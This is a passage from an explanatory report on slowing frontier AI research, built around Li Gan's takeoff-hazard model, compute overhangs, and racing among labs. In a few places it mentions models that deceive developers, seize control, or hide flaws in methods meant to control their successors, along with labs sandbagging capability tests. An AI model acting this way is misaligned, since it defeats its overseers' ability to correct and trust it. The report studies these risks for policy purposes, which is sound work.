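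The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already impose a slowdown with almost no preparation, but that preparing would make it cheaper and more effective. It recommends vetting auditors in advance, agreeing on what they may see, and having labs share information about their compute and safety incidents. Engineers could develop ways to prove how a lab uses its chips without revealing its secrets. The project thinks the most useful trial would require labs to use 5% to 20% of their compute for published safety research. Even a trial of that size would increase safety research immediately.

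Legal preparation may take longer than the technical work. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines how American law would treat limits on dangerous AI research. Classifying research as secret would be difficult because courts allow prior restraint, an order forbidding publication in advance, only under narrow conditions. Requiring government approval for new models would run into limits on how agencies make rules. Congress could reduce the second problem by giving an agency clear authority before an emergency.

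If governments wait to impose restrictions, they may never do so. The AI Futures Project warns that labs may already have passed more dangerous milestones by the time officials agree that AI can replace human programmers. A law could instead make a compute share or waiting period take effect automatically when models reach a given score on tests of AI research. Labs would then have a reason to keep their scores down, and auditors would have to detect deliberate underperformance.

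## Does slower capabilities research make AI safer?

Slowing capabilities research makes AI safer if safety researchers learn enough in the extra time. If they learn little, the slowdown mainly prolongs the period in which dangerous models can cause harm. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of a catastrophe, so estimates of the benefit depend on judgement.

In November 2026 Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, analyzed this trade-off in several papers that use the same model. An earlier section used some of the model's results on who should pay for safety research. The version described here covers a single lab during a takeoff period and leaves out its competitors.

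### Compute, capability, knowledge and hazard

The lab divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Its total compute, *K*, doubles every six months whatever it does. Capability, *F*, rises from 0 (AI that automates software engineering) to 1 (AI that surpasses top experts in every field). If the lab uses a share *x* of its compute for capabilities research, then

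pace of capability = *φ*(*F*) × √(*xK*)

The square root means the lab needs four times as much compute to double its pace. The factor *φ*(*F*) represents how much AI helps researchers. With the same compute, research goes ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff period as at the start.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which makes every later model less dangerous:

hazard per month = (*h* + *k* × pace) × *e*⁻ˢ

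The hazard is the rate at which people irreversibly lose control of AI, if they haven't lost it already. It has two sources:

- *h* is the danger of having a model in use for a month. The longer a model runs, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions.
- *k* is the danger of gaining one unit of capability, because a stronger model may behave in ways nobody expects. The lab runs this risk once for each step, however long the step takes.

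The probability of a catastrophe is 1 − *e*⁻ᴴ, where *H* is the hazard added up over the whole takeoff period. If *H* is 1.386, the probability is 75%.

### A year of safety research

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives a worked example in which a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% probability of ending in catastrophe. That probability would fall to about 40% if a government required outside assessors to estimate each lab's risk and capped it. Gan treats this cap as equivalent to an initial one-year pause in capabilities research while safety research continues at its usual level. Several of the paper's numbers come from the AI Futures Project.

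A probability of 40% corresponds to a total hazard of 0.511. About 0.018 of this comes from having the first model in use during the pause, which leaves 0.493 for everything afterwards. Without the pause, the later hazard would have been 1.386. The year of safety research therefore multiplies it by

0.493 / 1.386 = 0.356

or about 0.36. Each month adds 0.086 to *S* and removes about 8.3% of the hazard still to come.

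This factor depends heavily on the judgement behind it. If the cap lowered the probability of catastrophe only to 60%, the same calculation would give a factor of 0.64, so a year of safety research would remove about a third of later hazard instead of almost two thirds.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgement |
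| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Probability with a cap on risk | 40% | AI Futures Project's judgement, which Gan treats as a one-year pause |
| Compute growth | Doubles every six months | Illustration, close to the recent growth of Anthropic's compute spending |
| Use of compute at full speed | 50% capabilities, 5% safety, 45% customers | Assumption |
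| Hazard from having models in use | Half of the total | Assumption |
| Hazard in the second half of the capability scale | Three quarters of the total | Assumption |

These are inputs to a scenario, and Gan doesn't present the results as forecasts. Other estimates of the risk are much lower. Samotsvety Forecasting estimated a 25% chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5% to 10%. The model also assumes that the danger ends when AI surpasses all human experts, for example because an AI that is still under control can help align its successors. The totals are less reliable if the greatest danger comes after that point.

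### Half the compute, four more months

Because the speed of capabilities research scales with the square root of its compute, halving that compute cuts the speed to 1/√2, or about 71%, of what it would have been with the same model and total compute. Compute also keeps growing, so a slower lab has more of it when it reaches the later stages.

With compute doubling every six months, its square root doubles every twelve. The research a lab has done after *t* months is then proportional to 2^(*t*/12) − 1. At full speed, reaching the end takes 2^(18/12) − 1 = 1.83 units. A lab with half the compute for capabilities research needs the same total, so

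0.71 × (2^(*t*/12) − 1) = 1.83

which gives *t* = 22.1 months. The help from AI drops out of the comparison because both labs get the same help at the same level of capability. Without compute growth, the takeoff period would last 25.5 months.

The next table shows the effect of larger cuts when safety research stays at 5% of compute and customers get the rest. The probability for a 25% share comes from solving the model's equations for that case. The other results are from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026).

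| Compute for capabilities research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 25% | 22.1 months | 66% |
| 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |

The lab has to cut its compute for capabilities research by 85% to gain a year. A rule that cut it by 10% would hardly change the date or the risk.

### When slowing down backfires

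An example with invented numbers shows how a slowdown can increase the danger. A lab increases its models' capability in five steps. Each step adds a hazard of 0.05, and each month a model is in use adds 0.01. Safety knowledge reduces both hazards. For simplicity, the knowledge the lab has when it completes a step applies until it completes the next.

| | Two months per step | Four months per step |
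|---|---|---|
| Safety research teaches nothing | 30% chance of catastrophe | 36% |
| Each month of it removes 8.3% of later hazard | 19% | 16% |

The slower lab keeps each model in use for twice as many months, which makes the lab more dangerous unless its researchers learn something in that time.

The same thing happens in Gan's model. If safety research teaches nothing, limiting capabilities research to 7.7% of compute raises the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 80%, instead of lowering it to 47%. Gan also considered a lab that uses about 15% of its compute for safety. Slowing this lab slightly reduces the hazard as long as safety research is at least 16% as productive as the scenario assumes. At that level, a month of ordinary safety research removes about 1.4% of later hazard. So slowing capabilities research could still reduce the hazard if the scenario greatly overestimates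 how productive safety research is, but not if safety research teaches nothing.

A government could reduce the danger of waiting by also withdrawing the most dangerous models from use. Customers would lose more, and withdrawal wouldn't help if somebody had already stolen a copy.

### Who should give up compute for safety?

A lab can do more safety research without slowing capabilities research if it uses compute that would otherwise serve customers, as explained earlier. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue more generally in *Radical Optionality* that making AI safer needn't slow progress, because some policies reduce risk with little effect on innovation.

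In the model, taking compute from capabilities research reduces the hazard 25% more than taking the same amount from customers, because it also gives safety researchers more time. But each percentage point taken from capabilities research postpones the end of the takeoff period by 0.11 months. If customers can use all the compute freed from this research when the period ends, their share rises from 45% to 95%, so the delay makes them wait for a large increase. If the freed chips are poorly suited to serving customers, customers lose little from the delay except earlier access to better models.

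| Source of compute for safety | Hazard removed per unit of lost customer services |
|---|---|
| Customers | 0.084 |
| Capabilities research, if customers can later use all the freed compute | 0.062 |
| Capabilities research, if they can use none of it | 0.111 |

The two sources are equally good if customers end up with 63.5% of the lab's compute after the takeoff period. Above that threshold it is cheaper to take compute from customers, and below it from capabilities research. (The 64% in an earlier section measures something else, the share of compute that a lab uses for research during the takeoff period.)

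Real labs may be on either side of the 64% threshold, above which taking compute from capabilities research is cheaper whatever happens to the freed chips. Gan cites estimates that about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending went to research and development in 2024, and about half in 2025. Customers' responses to prices also matter. Studies of token sales suggest that the value of extra AI services falls quickly as customers get more of them. If so, customers lose a lot when a lab cuts their already limited supply, which favours taking the compute from capabilities research instead.

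The timing of safety research matters as much as its source. In the earlier example, customers gave up 11.5% of their services and the probability of catastrophe fell from 75% to 51%. The lab in that example starts with more than a third of its compute on safety and returns to 5% after about 15 months. If it keeps safety research at 14.8% of compute throughout, customers give up the same amount but the probability falls only to 58%. What the lab learns early protects against more of the later danger, and customers lose less at the start because the models are weaker and the lab has less compute.

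Slowing capabilities research as well, which makes almost no difference at that price, matters more if customers give up more.

| Services given up during the takeoff period | Compute from customers only | From both, if customers can later use all freed compute | From both, if they can use none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| 34.5% | 36% | 34% | 28% |
| 69.1% | 30% | 21% | 14.5% |

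The last three columns show the probability of catastrophe under the best plans Gan found. Most of the first large reduction in risk requires no slowdown. To get the risk much lower, the lab also has to take compute from capabilities research.

A regulator would also need to know whether safety research advances capabilities. In Gan's tests, not knowing this could leave the risk 5.9 percentage points higher than under the best rule of the same kind that an informed regulator could choose. When safety research didn't advance capabilities, uncertainty about how it works raised the risk by at most 0.15 points. The tests covered only rules that keep each share of compute constant, and didn't include safety research so weak that slowing capabilities research backfires.

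### Early delay or late delay?

People often suggest moving fast now and slowing down later, when models are more dangerous and more useful to study. The value of an extra month depends on two quantities:

hazard saved = (knowledge gained × hazard still ahead) − hazard of waiting

At the start of the takeoff period this gives 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117. The first model is relatively safe and nearly all the danger lies ahead. Towards the end, the lab already has a dangerous model in use and less danger lies ahead. From about month 16, waiting another month with ordinary safety research adds more hazard than it removes.

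This weakens the case for rules that delay research mainly near the end. A rule that lets labs use only older models for capabilities research, for example, has its greatest effect when models are improving fastest. In Gan's scenario, if safety research produced no new knowledge, a one-year delay from this rule would raise the probability of catastrophe by 17 percentage points. A one-year delay from limiting compute for capabilities research would raise it by 5 points.

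Safety research might still be more valuable if done later, as Amodei argued when he said the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense. Gan tested this with a one-year pause in which the lab moves its capabilities compute to safety research, then follows its original path a year late.

| What changes as models improve | Best start for the pause | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
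|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | At once | 15% | 15% |
| Safety research becomes three times as productive | At once | 15% | 15% |
| Half of early safety knowledge becomes useless | Month 2 | 31% | 31% |
| Both | Month 9 | 30% | 27% |

Even if research becomes more productive later, the lab gains from a late pause only if much of what it learned earlier goes out of date. Amodei's comparison with studying bacteria to understand human psychology implies that early knowledge hardly carries over, so his position is closest to the last row. But Gan's takeoff period begins with AI that can automate software engineering, so the model can't be used to judge whether a pause in 2023 would have been worthwhile.

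### Can a government promise low risk and a short delay?

A government may want to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling while delaying AI by no more than a year, so that a foreign rival can't catch up. Whether it can do both depends on how productive safety research is.

Gan sets the ceiling at a combined hazard of about 0.049 a month for three labs, or 0.016 each. Without any safety knowledge, using the final model would create a hazard about 57 times this ceiling, which would have to be halved about 5.8 times to get below it. Even if a lab used all its compute for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so reaching the ceiling would take at least 17.2 months. The takeoff period can last at most 30 months, which is 18 months at full speed plus the year of delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan can get below the ceiling within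 those 30 months.

If the productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value, one plan reduces the probability of catastrophe to 8% or less. The lab spends a year only on safety research and then repeats its original path. By then it has four times as much compute, so matching its original pace of capabilities research takes 12.5% of the total instead of 50%. It uses the rest for safety, and customers get nothing for the full 30 months. Few companies could survive that long without customers. If the productivity is between 57% and 69% of the assumed value, the question remains open.

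If safety research is as productive as assumed, a less drastic plan is enough. The lab works only on safety for 7.5 months, then uses 21% of its compute for capabilities research, 40% for safety and 39% for customers. Customers still lose about half of their services over two years, or 4.1% over five years, and the risk is about 8%.

A government that sets a ceiling doesn't know how long the delay will be. Gan's ceiling causes a delay of 25 months if productivity is half what was assumed, and 52 months if it is a quarter. A fixed limit on compute for capabilities research has the opposite weakness, because the government can predict the delay but not how much safer AI will be.

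### Do safety researchers need stronger models?

An influential argument against slowing down is that safety research advances mainly when models do. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this argument before criticising it. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI at least as good as the best humans at every mental task. The argument is that researchers need to study advanced models because results from weak ones may not apply to strong ones. Advanced models might also do safety research themselves. If so, slowing capabilities research slows safety research too.

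Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that slower progress gives researchers more time with models at each level of capability. Suppose researchers complete 1 unit of safety work a month with the first generation of models, 2 with the second and 4 with the third. A fast lab replaces its model every four months and a slow lab every eight.

| | Fast lab | Slow lab |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work after one year | 28 | 16 |
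| Safety work before the fourth generation arrives | 28 | 56 |

After one year the slow lab has done less safety work, as the objection predicts. But it is still using its second generation of models, while the fast lab is about to release its fourth. If the danger comes from the fourth generation, the slow lab is much better prepared.

The reply is weaker if researchers quickly run out of things to learn from each model. If they learned everything useful from each generation in four months, both labs would have completed 28 units when the fourth generation arrived, and the slow lab would have gained nothing. In practice, the slow lab would probably gain something, but less than the reply suggests. Some failures only show up in stronger models, but researchers seem unlikely to fully understand any model within months of its release.

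Some plans to use AI for safety research make the objection more serious. OpenAI planned to build an AI alignment researcher about as capable as a human and use it to align stronger systems. It disbanded the team responsible in 2024, after reportedly failing to give the team the promised 20% of its compute. Google DeepMind also hopes that future AI can help people supervise other AI, or even do some of the supervision in their place. If these plans work, a month of work with an advanced model could produce as much safety research as people would in years.

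Some evidence suggests that AI can already do part of the work. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra in his papers and to write the simulations, while he directed the work and checked the output. Checking algebra and simulations is easier than checking whether an AI researcher has hidden a flaw in the methods meant to control its successor. METR's finding that AI help nearly doubled the pace at which Anthropic's models improved, covered in the previous section, concerns capabilities and doesn't show that AI speeds up safety research by as much.

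Slowing down would still be necessary even if AI systems became very productive researchers. Labs would have to choose whether to use these systems for safety or capabilities research, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competition to push labs towards capabilities. A slowdown that began once AI could do useful safety research would also give these systems more time to work before the next generation arrived.

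Much safety research is also useful only if someone can halt a model's development or release. A test may show that a model deceives its developers or could help attackers, but the result protects nobody if the company releases the model anyway. Methods for controlling untrustworthy models generally work only up to a certain level of capability, so a lab must be able to stop before its models exceed that level.

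Some risks don't depend on alignment. A government could use an obedient AI to seize power, or a rival could start a war to prevent this. Competition could lead people to hand over decisions to AI systems until they no longer control their own institutions. Passing laws and negotiating treaties takes time, and better models can't easily speed this up, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that AI can help with some social problems and cite evidence that language models can improve political discussion. A slowdown would give governments more time to act, a benefit that Gan's model leaves out.

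### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Economists disagree about whether people learn more about a technology by waiting or by using it. In a model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), as Joshua Gans summarises it, society learns about a technology's risks over time and should therefore adopt it gradually. Gans (2025) assumes that people learn from adoption itself, which generally favours faster adoption.

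Suppose an AI system has a fault that appears about once in a million hours of use. If people use it for 100,000 hours a month, they will probably take about ten months to find the fault, compared with about one month if they use it for a million hours a month. More use helps as long as people can repair the first failure. But if the fault is a tendency to seize control when an opportunity arises, they may not be able to.

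If a government slows capabilities research, people can keep using existing models, which reveals everyday faults, while researchers study the less visible ones. A ban on releasing finished models would restrict learning from use much more. Still, experience with today's models can't reveal every fault in future models.

In Gan's scenario, half of the usual progress in safety needs no dedicated compute and could come, for example, from studying models already in use. If that share were nine tenths, extra compute for safety would add little knowledge. The lab would then do better to cut compute for capabilities research, even if customers could later use all the freed chips, because a slower pace gives every kind of safety learning more time.

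### The case for speed

Advanced AI that stayed under control could cure diseases, speed up economic growth and perhaps slow ageing. People who die during a delay never receive these benefits. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a four-month delay would mean about 2 million more deaths.

That is a large loss, but a small reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh it. If the risk at full speed were only 5%, and safety research were as productive as in Gan's scenario, halving the compute for capabilities research would lower the risk by about one percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, that is about 80 million fewer expected deaths. On these numbers, the four-month delay is worthwhile unless the risk at full speed is below about 0.1%. The case for delay is weaker if losing control of AI wouldn't kill everyone, and delay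 does net harm if researchers learn little from safety work.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026) show that faster technological progress can lower total risk when the current state of the world is unsafe. For example, if nuclear weapons and pandemics create a 0.5% chance of catastrophe every year until better technology removes it, the total risk is 39% if that technology takes 100 years to arrive and 22% if it takes 50. Growth may also help because richer people have less need for extra consumption and may be willing to spend more on safety.

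At the same assumed rate of 0.5% a year, a four-month delay adds less than 0.2 percentage points of risk from other causes, well below the one point it removes in the example above. But the added risk grows with the length of the delay, so an indefinite moratorium is much harder to defend on these grounds than a delay of a year or two.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also treat technology as a single quantity that moves faster or slower. But slowing only capabilities research would let other protective work, such as vaccine development, continue with existing AI models. That work would lose the extra help that stronger models would have given, which could still be a large loss if those models were much better at science.

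## Would a slowdown be followed by a faster jump?

A pause in capabilities research would probably lead to faster progress afterwards if labs kept adding chips during the pause and could use them all for research once it ended. This would cancel part of the delay, but probably not all. A government could prevent most of this speedup by limiting either the supply of chips or how much compute labs may use for research after the pause.

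The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised this objection in a reply to Grace's essay. He argued that a slowdown would build up overhangs of both compute and more efficient algorithms, which would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over later. According to Gan, Nick Bostrom also lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause can backfire. Even the AI Futures Project, which supports pacing, compares unused compute to "dry tinder". The argument runs as follows:

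- Chips keep accumulating during the pause.
- Researchers keep finding better algorithms.
- The pause ends, and labs may use everything at once.
- Capabilities then advance faster than they would have without the pause, so people have less time to find and fix the problems of each new model.

### How much of the delay would remain?

Gan's takeoff model gives a rough answer. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research. The calculations below are arithmetic from that model and aren't forecasts.

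Suppose a lab stops all capabilities research for the first 12 months and then goes back to using half its compute for it. The lab now has four times as much compute, so its research starts at twice the original pace. The whole takeoff period, which lasts 18 months at full speed, needs 1.83 units of research, as in the previous section. Because the lab does none of it before month 12, it finishes in month *t*, where

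2^(*t*/12) − 2^(12/12) = 1.83

This gives *t* = 23.2. The takeoff period takes 11.2 months once research resumes, and it ends 5.2 months later than it would have without the pause. Faster research therefore offsets almost seven months of the twelve-month pause.

| Length of pause | Compute when it ends | Starting research pace | Takeoff period after the pause | Final delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
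| 6 months | 2 times | 1.4 times | 14.4 months | 2.4 months |
| 12 months | 4 times | 2 times | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 16 times | 4 times | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 60 months | 1,024 times | 32 times | 1 month | 43 months |

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gets the same 11.2 and 6.5 months for a country that secretly restarts development one or two years into a pause. The five-year row matches the length of the pause in the AI Futures Project's plan for an agreement between the United States and China. It is an extreme case, because labs would have to keep doubling their compute for five years without training on it. The plan's pause would also begin at a later stage, when AI has reached the level of top human experts.

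In this model, a lab that pauses reaches every level of capability later than one that carries on, but then moves to the next level faster. After a 12-month pause, it moves 100% faster at the start of the takeoff period and 35% faster at the end. It takes 2.1 months instead of 2.9 to get through the second half of the capability scale, where Gan puts three quarters of the danger.

### Is faster progress more dangerous?

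Faster progress after a pause can even reduce the risk, because each dangerous model is in use for less time before its successor arrives. Gan finds that if safety research yields nothing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. Waiting that early adds little danger, and the lab then passes through the later stages more quickly. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the lab has a more dangerous model in use during those 12 months.

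This result assumes that a step in capability is equally dangerous at any speed. Suppose a step takes two months and carries a 1% risk per month, for a total of about 2%. Doubling the speed shortens the step to one month. If the monthly risk also doubles, the total stays at about 2%, but if it quadruples because researchers have too little time to test the new model, the total rises to 4%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that faster catch-up could add risk in this way, and this seems the most serious version of the objection.

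The catch-up matters less when safety research is productive. In the immediate one-year pause described earlier, the lab moves its capabilities compute to safety research and then returns to its original pace. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If the pause starts in month 1.5 and the lab then goes back to using half its compute for capabilities research, the probability falls to 20%. In this scenario, the faster progress therefore offsets at most about five points of a reduction of up to 60.

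### Would companies keep buying chips?

Gan assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever the lab does. No frontier lab has gone through a long pause, so there is little evidence about how buyers would react.

The assumption is probably close to the truth for a pause of a year or less. Data centres take years to plan and build, so companies would already have ordered much of the equipment that arrived during the pause. They could use it to serve customers, and a lab that expected the pause to end would want to be ready.

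A longer or indefinite pause would weaken these reasons. Without better models, demand might grow more slowly, and chips bought early would be out of date by the time labs could train on them. If a lab's compute doubled only once during a 12-month pause, the takeoff period would then last 14.4 months and end 8.4 months late. If its compute didn't grow, the lab couldn't catch up at all, and the delay would be the full 12 months.

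Some rules could also encourage labs to buy more chips. Gan notes that a lab with a fixed research share could invest in more compute to restore its speed. A lab that may use only 5% of its compute for capabilities research, instead of 50%, needs ten times as much total compute to do the same amount of research. It would have to find paying customers for most of the other 95%, which limits how much compute it can add.

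### How much algorithmic progress needs large experiments?

A pause on large training runs may still let researchers look for better algorithms in small experiments. Suppose labs keep a quarter of their usual research compute for this, and small experiments are as useful as large ones. In the model, the pace of research scales with the square root of compute, so research continues at half its usual pace. A 12-month pause then delays the end of the takeoff period by only 2.8 months.

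Small experiments are probably less useful than that. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of about 3,360 between 2012 and 2023. Measured on a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from changes that help large models more than small ones. Changes that help models of every size made training only about 2.6 times as efficient.

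Two changes explain most of the progress from 2017 to 2023. Developers replaced older neural networks with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and they found a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of what looked like steady discovery came from using a few good ideas at ever larger scale. A pause that stopped training runs from growing would then also slow algorithmic progress. But the estimate is partly an extrapolation, and it covers only pretraining up to 2023, leaving out newer methods such as training models to reason step by step.

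The same finding implies that the jump after a pause could be larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if a lab has enough compute to take advantage of them. Let *A* be the quality of the algorithms and *T* the compute used for training. Capability is *A* × *T* while *A* is smaller than *T*, but it can't exceed *T*². The table uses invented numbers to illustrate a pause that forbids larger training runs but allows runs of the old size.

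| | Before the pause | End of the pause | After larger runs resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for training, *T* | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Quality of algorithms, *A* | 8 | 40 | 40 |
| Capability if algorithms help at any scale | 80 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Capability if they need enough compute | 80 | 100 | 1,600 |

In the last row, capability barely changes during the pause and then rises 16-fold. Until the rise, someone who watched only test scores would think the pause had worked. But researchers probably couldn't improve algorithms that much without large experiments, because it would be hard to tell which ideas work at a large scale.

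A pause could also change the direction of research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because their compute was growing. With a fixed amount of compute, they might look for methods that use it better, and could then achieve more during a pause than past progress suggests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) mainly assumes that the gain from better algorithms is the same at every scale, but acknowledges that it may grow with compute and leaves the question for later research.

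Secrecy makes the overhang harder to measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that a frontier company may keep its algorithmic improvements secret from the rest of the industry. During a pause, a lab could save up these improvements and use them all in its first new model, and a regulator might have no idea how large the jump would be.

### Controlling chips or controlling algorithms

A limit on hardware prevents chips from piling up, as they can during a pause on training. The table uses the same model to compare policies that last for the first 12 months of the takeoff period.

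| Policy | Compute at month 12 | End of takeoff period | Time spent in the second half of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 4 times | Month 18 | 2.9 months |
| Research stops, compute keeps growing | 4 times | Month 23.2 | 2.1 months |
| Research continues, compute stops growing | Unchanged | Month 25.1 | 4 months |
| Both stop | Unchanged | Month 30 | 2.9 months |

Stopping the growth of compute for a year delays the end by 7.1 months, more than stopping all capabilities research does. It also slows progress in the most dangerous stage instead of speeding it up. The lab continues its research all year, but it never regains the compute growth it missed.

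However, a hardware limit also takes compute away from customers and safety researchers. By month 12, they have a quarter of what they would otherwise have had. In Gan's model, safety research depends on its share of compute and not on the total amount, so the model leaves out part of this harm.

A hardware limit could also leave an overhang outside the labs. Chip makers might build more factories or store chips they can't sell, and then flood the market when the limit ends. To prevent this, a government would have to control production as well as purchases, which is difficult because most advanced chips are made in Taiwan.

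Controlling algorithms directly would be harder still. Inspectors can count chips and visit factories, but a researcher can explain a new training method in a short message. Officials would also have to decide whether a small change to a product hides an important advance, and rivals might copy the advance before officials had decided. Controls on people and publications would also affect safety researchers, because they use many of the same methods as capabilities researchers.

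Still, slowing the spread of algorithms could do more to keep a leader ahead of a rival than slowing the growth of hardware. In one of Gan's examples, a rival six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Halving the growth rate of the rival's research capacity raises that to 13.3 months, while halving the rate at which it absorbs the leader's algorithms raises it to 14.9. The example assumes that the rival initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader, and it doesn't include the cost or difficulty of either policy.

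### How to end a pause gradually

The simplest remedy is to keep a limit on research after the pause. If a lab may use only 12.5% of its compute for capabilities research after a year's pause, it progresses at its original pace and the full 12-month delay remains. If the government allows 25%, the period lasts 14.4 months and ends 8.4 months later than it would have without the pause. Regulators could start at 12.5% and raise the limit if each new model passed its safety tests.

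Having labs use their chips for customers during the pause doesn't by itself remove the overhang, because labs can move the chips back to research in a day. It may even enlarge the overhang, since the extra revenue can pay for more chips. But customers who depend on the service would object if a lab suddenly withdrew most of it, and a legal minimum share for customers would prevent the lab from doing so. Under the 70% customer and 25% safety shares described earlier, a lab that had 100 units of compute before a one-year pause would have 400 afterwards, but could use the equivalent of 40 for capabilities research, including spillovers from safety research, compared with 51 before the pause.

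The AI Futures Project also suggests altering data centres so that they can run models but not train them. If the alteration were hard to reverse, a government could release chips for training a few at a time. For international agreements, which could last much longer than domestic rules, the project has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", under which a country that broke the agreement could expect to lose its chips. This would remove the overhang just when it became dangerous, but would also destroy equipment that customers and safety researchers rely on.

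The same international plan would make all AI research public. Labs couldn't save up secret improvements, and regulators could see how much algorithms had advanced before they ended the pause. The drawback is that every developer would have the improvements when training resumed.

### Which policies are most exposed to the objection?

| Policy | What can build up | What happens when it ends |
|---|---|---|
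| Pause on training, then no limits | Chips and untested algorithms | A fast jump |
| Pause, then a capped research share | Chips, mostly in use by customers | Little or no jump while the cap holds |
| Only older models may do AI research | Newer models that labs already own | A jump, since labs can use them for research at once |
| Limit on chip production | Algorithms | A smaller jump, as compute grows from a lower level |

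The objection is therefore strongest against a pause with a fixed end date and no plan for what follows. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would avoid part of the problem, because its pause would end only once a new department had written safety rules. Those rules could limit the pace of research, but they might not, and the pause wouldn't stop labs from buying chips. Sanders's separate bill against new data centres would only partly limit those purchases.

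## What happens if only some companies or countries slow down?

A lab that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals and removes only part of the danger, because they continue their research. A country that leads in AI can probably slow its labs for about a year without falling behind, if current estimates of its lead are right. A longer slowdown would need an agreement that each side can verify, and the United States and China have only begun to talk.

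### Why labs race

Gan adds competition to the takeoff model used in the last two sections. Three identical labs each choose how much of their compute to use for capabilities research. Arriving first improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize but doesn't guarantee it. A lab one year ahead of both rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

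Arriving a month earlier raises a lab's expected payoff by about 2.75%. Getting the money sooner accounts for 0.25% and better odds of winning the prize for 2.5%. If the lab waits instead, it lowers the hazard, but only by a third as much as if all three labs waited. It will therefore accept another month's delay only if the same delay by all three would cut the total hazard by at least

3 × 0.0275 = 0.0825

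A common rule that delays every lab equally doesn't change anyone's odds of winning. Under such a rule, the labs lose only 0.25% a month, so as a group they gain from any delay that cuts the hazard by more than 0.0025, a threshold 33 times lower than for a lab that delays alone.

| How the labs choose their pace | Compute for capabilities research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
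|---|---|---|---|
| They race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, and each counts its rivals' losses as its own | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, and a lottery awards the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| They follow the common rule that is best for them as a group | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

On average, the contest for the prize accounts for 65% of the 69-point gap in probability between racing and the common rule. That is the average of two figures. Removing the contest first lowers the probability by 63 points, or 91% of the gap, but if labs already count their rivals' losses, removing it lowers the probability by only 27 points, or 39%. The average falls to 44% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

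Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would use 50% of their compute for capabilities research. The model therefore can't prove that real labs hurry mainly to win a prize. The 69-month figure isn't a recommendation either. The common rule nearly halts capabilities research, and it is best only for the labs, because the calculation leaves out foreign rivals and what customers lose by waiting.

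More competitors make the race more dangerous. Going from two labs to four shortens the takeoff period from about 28 months to less than 15 and raises the probability of catastrophe from 53% to 81%. Bueno de Mesquita and others (2026) reach a similar conclusion through a different mechanism, according to Gan. In their model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more labs shifts those resources towards speed.

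Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that share the risk of a disaster. As Gan summarises their results, the firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Similarly, in Grace's game in the first section, mutual restraint became possible once ruin was likely enough. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities, which supports putting outside evaluators inside labs.

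### What one lab's restraint achieves

The next table shows what happens in Gan's model when one lab cuts its capabilities research and the other two respond as they like.

| Cautious lab's capabilities research | Each rival's capabilities research | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if all three labs made the same cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of compute | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
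| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

If only one of the three labs slows down, it achieves 27% to 30% of what a common rule would. Its rivals also slow down a little, because they gain less from extra speed when a competitor is falling behind. But a voluntary promise by all three labs to keep to the slow pace wouldn't last, since each could gain by breaking it.

Amodei is more hopeful about setting an example. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. Gan's model leaves out such influence. It may explain why OpenAI also promised to admit outside evaluators, but a lab gives up far less by admitting evaluators than by delaying for months.

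Requiring labs to use a minimum share of compute for safety helps less than it seems to if they can still choose their speed. In the model, requiring every lab to use 25% of its compute for safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%. Safer research makes racing more attractive, so the labs raise capabilities research from 50% to 75% of compute. Adding a common limit on capabilities research would lower the probability to 4.1%.

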